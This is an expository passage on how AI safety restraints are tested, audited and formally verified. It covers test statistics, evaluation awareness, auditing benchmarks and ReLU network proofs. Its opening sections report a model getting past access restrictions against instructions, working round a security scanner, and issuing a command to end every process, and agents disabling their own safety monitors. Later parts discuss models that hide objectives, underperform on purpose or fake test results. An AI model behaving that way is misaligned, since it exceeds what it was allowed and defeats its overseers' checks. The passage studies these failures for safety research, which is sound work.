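Experiments like these use models that researchers deliberately altered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unforeseen behaviour in a model that the company was trying to make safe. The model could work unattended for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to it. In July 2026 the company reported that the model had failed in ways its earlier evaluations had not captured.

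Some of the failures came from persistence. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and, after about an hour of trying, got past the restrictions meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up before getting through, which is apparently part of the reason the restrictions had seemed adequate.

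Other failures involved sequences of actions. When a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, the model found another way to do it. OpenAI explains that each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the result. The case closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, except that a scanner blocked the first route instead of a penalty.

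A check on single actions can miss a forbidden combination even if it applies its own standard correctly to each action. Schneider's monitor could catch such a combination because it records earlier steps, but only if its designers had written a rule against it. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole sequence for signs that the model is getting round a restriction, and can pause the session so that the user can examine it.

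OpenAI suspended access while it built this monitor and made other changes. It then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity, though that seems generous in at least one case. The model had issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

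After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This evidence from real work is encouraging, but the use was limited and the monitor can flag only behaviour it recognises. A pause also has to take effect, and in the company's training run that September it did not do so automatically. Two agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and in October 2026 OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

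### Fixes that generalised

Several results suggest that a fix can prevent failures other than the one that prompted it. If no fix did, developers would never catch up with a model that kept failing in new ways.

OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new evaluations, and reports that improving the model's results on these also made it behave more safely in actual use. Part of the improvement came from training the model to remember its instructions, which it had done less well as its tasks grew longer. This training kept it aligned for longer. A single fix like this can prevent many different violations, including some that nobody has listed. However, OpenAI did not publish the size of the improvement, and it made several changes at about the same time.

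Wang and colleagues found that harmless training examples, even ones unrelated to alignment, could reverse emergent misalignment. The correction seems to have generalised in the same way as the misbehaviour. They also found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before their ordinary tests detected any misalignment, so developers could use it as an early warning, but only of misbehaviour that involves a feature they already know about.

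Another method, inoculation prompting, changes what a model learns from bad behaviour that its developers cannot entirely keep out of training. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or asks for the behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. A model that cheats on a test without permission may learn to be the kind of assistant that cheats. If the prompt allows cheating, the same action is obedience and is less likely to teach the model to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this limited the spread of misalignment from cheating. Developers still have to know which behaviour to name, but they do not have to predict every form the resulting misbehaviour might take.

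Developers can also teach a model the reasons for a rule, in the hope that it will apply them to cases missing from the training examples. The evidence that this works is mixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, explanations in the training answers helped much less with requests whose misleading wording hid what the user was asking for than on a test that included plainly worded requests.

Minder and colleagues found that starting their constitution-based reflections early helped with unfamiliar moral dilemmas but not with resisting harmful requests. They did not test whether the benefit carried over to long tasks with tools, and the Intuit results give reason to expect that it would not.

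## What testing can show

Developers usually check a restraint by giving the model requests that might bring out the unwanted behaviour and counting the failures. The count can support a precise claim about the failure rate, but only for situations like those tested. Detecting very rare failures requires an enormous or cleverly designed test. The count can also mislead if the model recognises that someone is testing it.

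### What a clean record proves

Suppose a restraint fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can rule out a failure rate of *p* at 95% confidence if a restraint that bad would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* < 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* > ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. Equivalently, *n* clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/*n*.

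| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Claude Haiku 5.5 had no failures on 300 harmful requests about elections. If the requests were independent and typical of their kind, this result puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate just below 1%. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on how likely a bad restraint was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

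If testers see one failure, they need 473 trials instead of 299 to show that the failure rate is below 1%. If the developers retrain the model to correct the failure, they have to start the count again. Repeating the old requests doesn't help much, because the model may have learned to handle those requests but not others like them.

Independence is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the next. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

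1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth only about 153 independent ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends this correction only as a rough guide.

Kaur gives an example of how published figures can leave the failure rate unclear. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. That figure matters most to users because it would show how often a response is bad.

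### How far a result should shift belief

Kaur's paper, a July 2026 preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, also asks how much a clean record should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 request in 1,000 or half as many, and testers want to know which. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result would be in each case:

Λ = Pr(result at the higher rate) / Pr(result at the lower rate)

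The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio Λ. If Λ is 1, the odds don't change, and if it is well below 1, the result strongly favours the lower rate.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the model passes all of them, the ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 44% chance instead of 50%. This is almost no evidence, mainly because the test is small rather than because the two rates are close. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing a test of 520 requests, so a pass is only weak evidence against that failure rate even when the alternative is a model that never fails.

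The same test is much more informative about common faults. If the candidate failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure give a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They can provide a good deal of evidence about frequent failures, but a failure that is half as common requires about twice as many prompts.

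How small the ratio needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Release is the better choice on average when the ratio is at most

1 / (*L* × *O*)

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is then justified only if the test results are at most one hundredth as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it takes 92,097.

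The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it with a calculator, but one of the paper's comparisons is easy to misread. Kaur calculates that when the higher rate is 1%, a clean record on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1% predicts about five failures in 520 prompts. The comparison therefore does not show that a clean record outweighs a failure pointing the other way. When the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a single failure does count against the model, with a ratio of 1.54.

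### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

The calculation also applies to red teaming, in which people or programs actively try to make a model misbehave. Let *q₁* be the probability that the attempt succeeds against an unsafe model and *q₀* the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*))^*n*

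Suppose a team of experts would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they try once and fail, the chance of that result is 0.1 for an unsafe model and 0.9 for a safe one, a ratio of 0.11. Now suppose a set of fixed prompts draws harmful answers from unsafe models at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and from safe models at a rate of 1 in 2,000. It would take about 4,400 clean results from these prompts to give equally strong evidence that a model is safe.

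Suppose a second team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones. A single failure gives a ratio of 0.67, and even five independent failures give 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. If a team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failures would provide no evidence. These rates are illustrative, but they show why the proportion of successful attacks, which many evaluations report, is not enough to judge a test.

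Kaur warns that a hundred prompts from one expert count as a single trial if the expert chooses each one based on the last answer. Independent trials would each need a fresh start, preferably with a different expert.

To estimate *q₁*, testers need a positive control, a model they know to have the fault. If their method rarely finds the fault there, not finding it in another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it. Kaur observes that developers often build such models but almost never publish the results. Estimating *q₀* is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe.

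### From the test to actual use

Even an excellent test covers only the kinds of situation that its designers included. Suppose a restraint passes 3,000 independent trials, which puts its failure rate on the tested kinds of situation below 0.1%. If a fraction *u* of real situations is of a kind absent from the test, the restraint might fail in all of them. The highest overall failure rate consistent with the test is then

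(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*

With *u* at 1%, this is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. Three million trials of the same kinds without a failure would lower it only to 1.0001%, because they would still leave the missing 1% untested.

A restraint is unlikely to fail in every unfamiliar situation. If developers assume that the failure rate there is at most ten times the tested limit, the overall bound falls to 0.11%. But most of that improvement comes from the assumption, which the test does nothing to support. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed, which is a reason for caution.

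A test can also cover every kind of situation but in different proportions from those in use. If no kind is more than *c* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *c* times the rate in the test. If *c* is 10, for example, 3,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in use. The bound no longer holds when someone is trying to defeat the restraint, because an attacker who finds one request that works can send it repeatedly.

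Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent everyday conversation, though their designers never meant them to. It matters more whether they resemble the requests of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection that would allow that comparison.

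Developers can make tests more representative of actual use by drawing cases from usage records, but those records don't include tasks that users have yet to try.

### Estimating rare failures

A failure can be rare because few requests trigger it, or because the model usually handles a request well but gives a bad answer once in thousands of attempts. Ordinary tests are poor at finding the second kind because they tend to sample only one or a few answers to each request.

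In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The mathematics of preference training predicts such increases.

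Ten thousand answers per request would be too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws answers from a less restrained version of the model and corrects for the difference. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of answer *x* under the original model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the less restrained version. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate from *k* answers is

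(1/*k*) × Σ (*p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)) × *h*(*xᵢ*)

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and a less restrained version gives one once in 5. Among 500 answers from the less restrained version, about 100 will be harmful. Each is weighted by 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

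In the experiments, this approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to get the same results. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It works best when the less restrained version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the less restrained version almost never gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

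The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests to models that do not reason at length before answering, so its accuracy for agents is unknown. They also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the request's risk across other wordings.

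Rare requests need a different approach. An early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), used very small models with one to four layers. Wu and Hilton selected tokens that the models produced on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

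Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, concentrating on the inputs most likely to produce the chosen token. Another split each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then recombined parts from different runs to create billions of artificial activations. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both beat ordinary sampling. They remained interested in the second approach because it does not require finding an input that causes the failure, which may be very difficult.

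*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a weakness in that approach. Two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Recombining them can therefore create activations that the model would rarely or never produce, which biases the estimate.

Researchers also struggle to check such methods, because they need to know the true rate of an event too rare to count. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes finding realistic, rare and verifiable events as a research topic in itself, and mainly uses events defined by whether particular tokens appear in the output. Success on such events is encouraging, but a harmful plan is much harder to define than the presence or absence of a word.

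### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than its developers tested. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert this probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
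3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1% score above −1.5 and 0.1% score above −1.2. The threshold rises by 0.3 each time the share falls tenfold, so the line predicts that 1 query in 100,000 will score above −0.6. The formula *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts these scores back to probabilities. The worst query in the test produces the behaviour about 4% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 should produce it about 16% of the time.

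The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly using the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average.

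The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they would give developers false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not reflect how it acts.

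The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Going from thousands of test queries to billions in use would mean extrapolating much further, with no way to check the result. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. Forecasting can therefore help account for the larger number of queries in use, but not for differences between those queries and the ones tested.

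Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using their estimates for individual queries to predict the worst result among other queries. The predictions were reliable, but all the queries were rewordings of the same 309 requests, so most of the supposedly unseen ones probably closely resembled queries used to make the predictions.

### Testing with and without the restraint

A model with refusal training may pass a test for reasons other than that training. Suppose it passes all 300 requests. If the same model without the training would fail on 0.5% of such requests, it would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300, so the result is weak evidence that the restraint works. If it would fail on 180 of the 300, the restraint clearly works on these requests. Running the unrestrained version also serves as a positive control, because its failures confirm that the test can bring out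 the behaviour.

Testing a model without its restraints also shows how much depends on them. A refusal that hides a dangerous ability needs strong protection, since further training or theft of the weights could expose that ability. The refusal matters less if the model lacks the ability, at least until the developers release a more capable model. Anthropic could make this distinction for influence campaigns because it had a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.

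*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish test results for their models both with and without restraints, using four models current in early 2025 as examples. The researchers had no access to unrestrained versions, so they tested the models' chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests.

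| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 are hard to tell apart by their chemistry scores alone, as are o1 and Gemini by their refusals alone. Together, the two measures suggest that o1's safety depended much more on its restraint than Gemini's did. The article describes the exercise as a demonstration and calls its own risk thresholds arbitrary. A multiple-choice test also measures knowledge better than the ability to carry out a dangerous project.

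When a system has several restraints, testers need to switch them off separately to find out whether each one works. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, a test of the complete system cannot reveal that refusal training has stopped working. If the model refuses every harmful request, the filter has nothing to block, and the test provides no evidence that the filter works.

### Models that recognise a test

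Everything so far assumes that a model treats a test like any other task. This may not hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In the formula for the gap between test and use, *u* is the share of real situations that differ in kind from the tests. If a model could always tell tests from real use and behaved well only in tests, *u* would be 100%, however realistic the tests seemed to people.

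*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange was part of a benchmark. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that labelled it an evaluation. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. On this measure, known as AUROC, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

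The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest. Part of the score may reflect the choice of transcripts, because chats made up 76% of the evaluations but 56% of the real use. A model that called every chat an evaluation and everything else real would score about 0.60. The models scored much higher than this, so they must have used other cues too.

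A model asked directly may recognise more than it would notice unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit. The true figures could be higher if a model conceals what it has recognised. The figures also don't measure whether recognition changes the model's behaviour.

Some models mention unprompted that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model mentioned testing so often that the results would have been unreliable.

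However, a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the activations that distinguished tests from ordinary use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet on questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention testing, and for most of the models it predicted this no better than a random direction did.

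Even so, when the researchers pushed the activations of several models towards the "test" end of the direction, the models talked about testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In one family of models, the direction already existed in the base model and became clearer after fine-tuning. The benchmark questions differed from ordinary conversations in style as well as purpose, so the direction may partly reflect the type of text. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that the type of text matters most for small models, and that larger ones respond more to context. Disguising the format of a test may therefore work less well as models grow.

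A more direct approach is to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the associated internal patterns. Certain kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful standing instructions and with misuse, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Most other results changed little. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might be somewhat more willing to help with misuse outside testing than its tests had suggested.

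The result has another possible explanation. A suspicious request may look like a test because it looks like an attempt at misuse, so the same internal patterns may help the model recognise both. Suppressing those patterns could then weaken a restraint that would have worked in real use. Thezvi remarks that finding out which explanation is right should not be very difficult. One way would be to check whether these patterns are active when real users make harmful requests.

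Measures of whether a model is aware of being tested can also disagree. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of this awareness in the later Claude Opus 4.8, along with a tendency to reason about how its answers would be graded, but found only modest effects on behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the company's report, notes that the model mentioned testing more often than its recent predecessors, while results from an automated auditing tool suggested the opposite. Anthropic apparently trusted the first measure. Until researchers understand why the measures disagree, a low score on one of them is weak evidence that a model cannot recognise a test.

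Evaluation awareness mainly makes tests of inhibitors less reliable. An override written in ordinary code applies the same rule in a test as in use, but if the model behaves well during the test, the override may have nothing to block. Testers can avoid this by triggering the override deliberately.

Developers can compare an inhibitor's failure rate in tests with its failure rate in monitored use. A higher rate in use would be a warning, though a harder mix of tasks could also explain it. A matching rate would be more reassuring if the monitor catches failures as reliably as the test does.

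## Inspection and proof

A model that passes every test may have learned to behave well in general, or only in situations like the tests, and developers cannot tell which by counting failures. They therefore look for other kinds of evidence. In an inspection, auditors search a model for objectives or habits that nobody intended. In a proof, researchers try to show mathematically that a system never behaves in a specified way.

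### Different aims, identical test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the problem with tests into a theorem. A test produces a finite set *H* of possible exchanges with the model. The model may also pick up a signal *z*, such as the style of the prompts, that is correlated with being tested. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what the model aims at, each of which determines how it acts. The theorem makes three assumptions:

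- The testers observe the model's behaviour only on *H*.
- The model's behaviour can depend on *z*.
- θ and θ′ lead to the same behaviour on *H* but different behaviour elsewhere.

The probability of an exchange is a product that includes the probability of each of the model's actions. The action probabilities are the same for θ and θ′ on *H*, so every test record is equally likely under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and repeating the test does not help distinguish them.

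Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a task in which an agent has to cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails surround a bridge, but in real use they are there only half the time. Two agents have identical test records, but one always avoids the lava, while the other avoids it only when it sees as many guardrails as in the tests and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

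The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit rather than a universal impossibility. To show that such models can exist, the paper describes a small Llama model fine-tuned to comply when a prompt clearly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal is only implicit. The example does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

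The paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. Let *I* be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is being tested, which measures how much the observations reveal about the test. If tests and real use are equally likely, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most

√(2*I*)

If *I* is 0.005, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a gap below 1 in 10,000 would require *I* to be under 5 billionths. Tests would then have to be almost indistinguishable from real use, but current models can tell the two apart far too well.

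Santos-Grueiro concludes that developers need evidence from inside the model, but warns that nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature corresponds to robustly good behaviour.

### Auditing games

Researchers can test auditors by planting something in a model and asking them to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in its reward, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. In another such exercise in 2025, Taylor and colleagues found that sending prompts and reading the answers was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

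The first game shows that people can uncover a concealed objective. But only four teams played, so the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Researchers also cannot repeat the game with the same people, who now know the answer.

AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of the human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Four models have each behaviour. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. One model in each pair had stronger training against confessing than the other.

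The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
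| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Summaries from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the help of a second model. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the two most successful tools, it did no better than with chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty made the agent's results worse because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those faults.

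Tools that read or alter a model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

The evidence from these tools also needs interpreting. One model had learned to oppose AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to regulation. Another model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

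Stronger auditors would probably get better results than Haiku 4.5, a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools.

### What a failed search proves

The success rates let us calculate how reassuring a failed search should be. If an auditor never reports a behaviour in a model that has none, the likelihood ratio for a failed search is 1 minus the auditor's success rate.

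The hardest models in AuditBench had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on them, averaged over all the tools, so a failed search gives a ratio of 0.78. Someone who thought a hidden behaviour was as likely as not should then lower the probability only to 44%. On the easiest models, with the most successful tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs. A failed search there gives a ratio of 0.13 and lowers the probability to 12%. Nobody knows which of these success rates is closer to the rate for a real model.

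Repeating a failed search adds less assurance than it would if each search were independent, because an auditor who has missed something once is likely to miss it again for the same reason. Using chat alone, the agent found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but found another, a habit of deferring to mistaken users, in only 17 of 64.

The assumption about false reports is also untested, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour. A company auditing its own model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has no answer key to check its suspicions against.

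Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural tendency may be more diffuse. The planting method can also leave traces. Models trained on documents confessed more readily, and having them continue plain text was an especially effective way to expose the behaviour, probably because their training data was plain text.

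On the other hand, a natural fault may be easy to find if the model has not learned to hide it. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, for example, by asking models ordinary questions. The detection rates in AuditBench therefore indicate how well auditors find planted behaviours, and could be too high or too low for natural ones.

A model's written reasoning can give auditors another view of what it is doing. This view is imperfect and changing because training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide misbehaviour, as Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*.

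### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the output. It tries either to prove that the network meets the requirement on every input in the set or to find an input on which the network fails. If the proof succeeds, the requirement holds in the strongest sense, at least for that set.

The usual approach is to bound the output of each layer in turn. The following example adapts a small network from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. Its units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. The network has one input *x*, two hidden units *a* and *b*, and one output *y*:

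*a* = ReLU(*x*)
*b* = ReLU(−*x*)
*y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and *y* must never exceed 1.5. The verifier works forwards:

1. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1.
2. After the ReLUs, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum *y* therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. It allows *a* and *b* to both be 1, which cannot happen because one of them is always 0. The verifier can tighten the bound by considering two cases. If *x* is at least 0, then *b* is 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, then *a* is 0 and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. *y* is therefore always below 1.5, as required.

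Each ReLU can be in one of two states, so a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues avoided most of these cases by splitting only when necessary and using each split to tighten the other bounds. After they had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the states of the rest.

### Proofs about aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues applied this method to 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and scored five instructions, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, based on the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. Engineers had previously checked such systems with 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the simulated points.

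For 42 of the networks, the verifier proved that they never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Another property, about a distant and slower aircraft, was harder to prove. The verifier took about 110 hours in total to prove it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

A third property was false for 35 networks. The researchers then decided the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction. The requirement had been wrong, and a proof would not have revealed this. The program also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its results are therefore not strictly guaranteed.

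Earlier specialised tools could only handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) report substantial progress since then for simple feed-forward networks, in which information passes straight from input to output, but they describe transformers, the networks behind most language models, as still "largely out of reach".

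Size is not the only obstacle for language models. Even an unlimited verifier would need a precise definition of harmful advice, which nobody has.

### Proofs built on an explanation

Without an explanation of how a network works, a verifier may have to consider a huge number of cases. A compact proof uses such an explanation to avoid most of them.

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 100 pairs of units like *a* and *b*, each pair with its own input between −1 and 1. Bounding one layer at a time gives an upper bound of 200. Checking every combination of positive and negative inputs gives the true maximum, 100, but requires 2^100 cases. Someone who understands that each pair removes the sign of its input can check the pairs separately. Two cases per pair show that it contributes at most 1, so 200 short checks prove that the total is at most 100.

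Such a proof also tests the explanation. The proof fails if the explanation is wrong, and the bound will be loose if the explanation leaves out something important.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, so developers have to trade the length of a proof against its tightness. Suppose each pair multiplies its result by a number between 0.99 and 1.01. A short proof can assume 1.01 for every pair, which gives a maximum of 101. A longer proof checks each multiplier, and if half are 0.99 and half are 1.01, it lowers the maximum to 100. These allowances compound in a deep network. If each layer's allowance widened the bound by 10%, the bound would be about 2,000 times too wide after 80 layers, the depth of a large Llama model. A useful compact proof therefore needs a nearly complete explanation of the network, which researchers do not have for any large language model.

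Another approach is to verify a readable program that stands in for the network. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) develops the first techniques for automatically checking programs in C-RASP, a small language that closely matches what some transformers can compute. No method can answer every question about these programs, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) identifies a restricted version of the language in which some quantities that cannot be computed in general become computable. A proof about the program applies to the network only where the two agree, and developers would have to establish that agreement separately.

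### How hard verification can get

Mathematicians have studied how difficult verification becomes in the worst case, and the answer depends on the type of system.

Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the input that causes it, but no known method finds such an input quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

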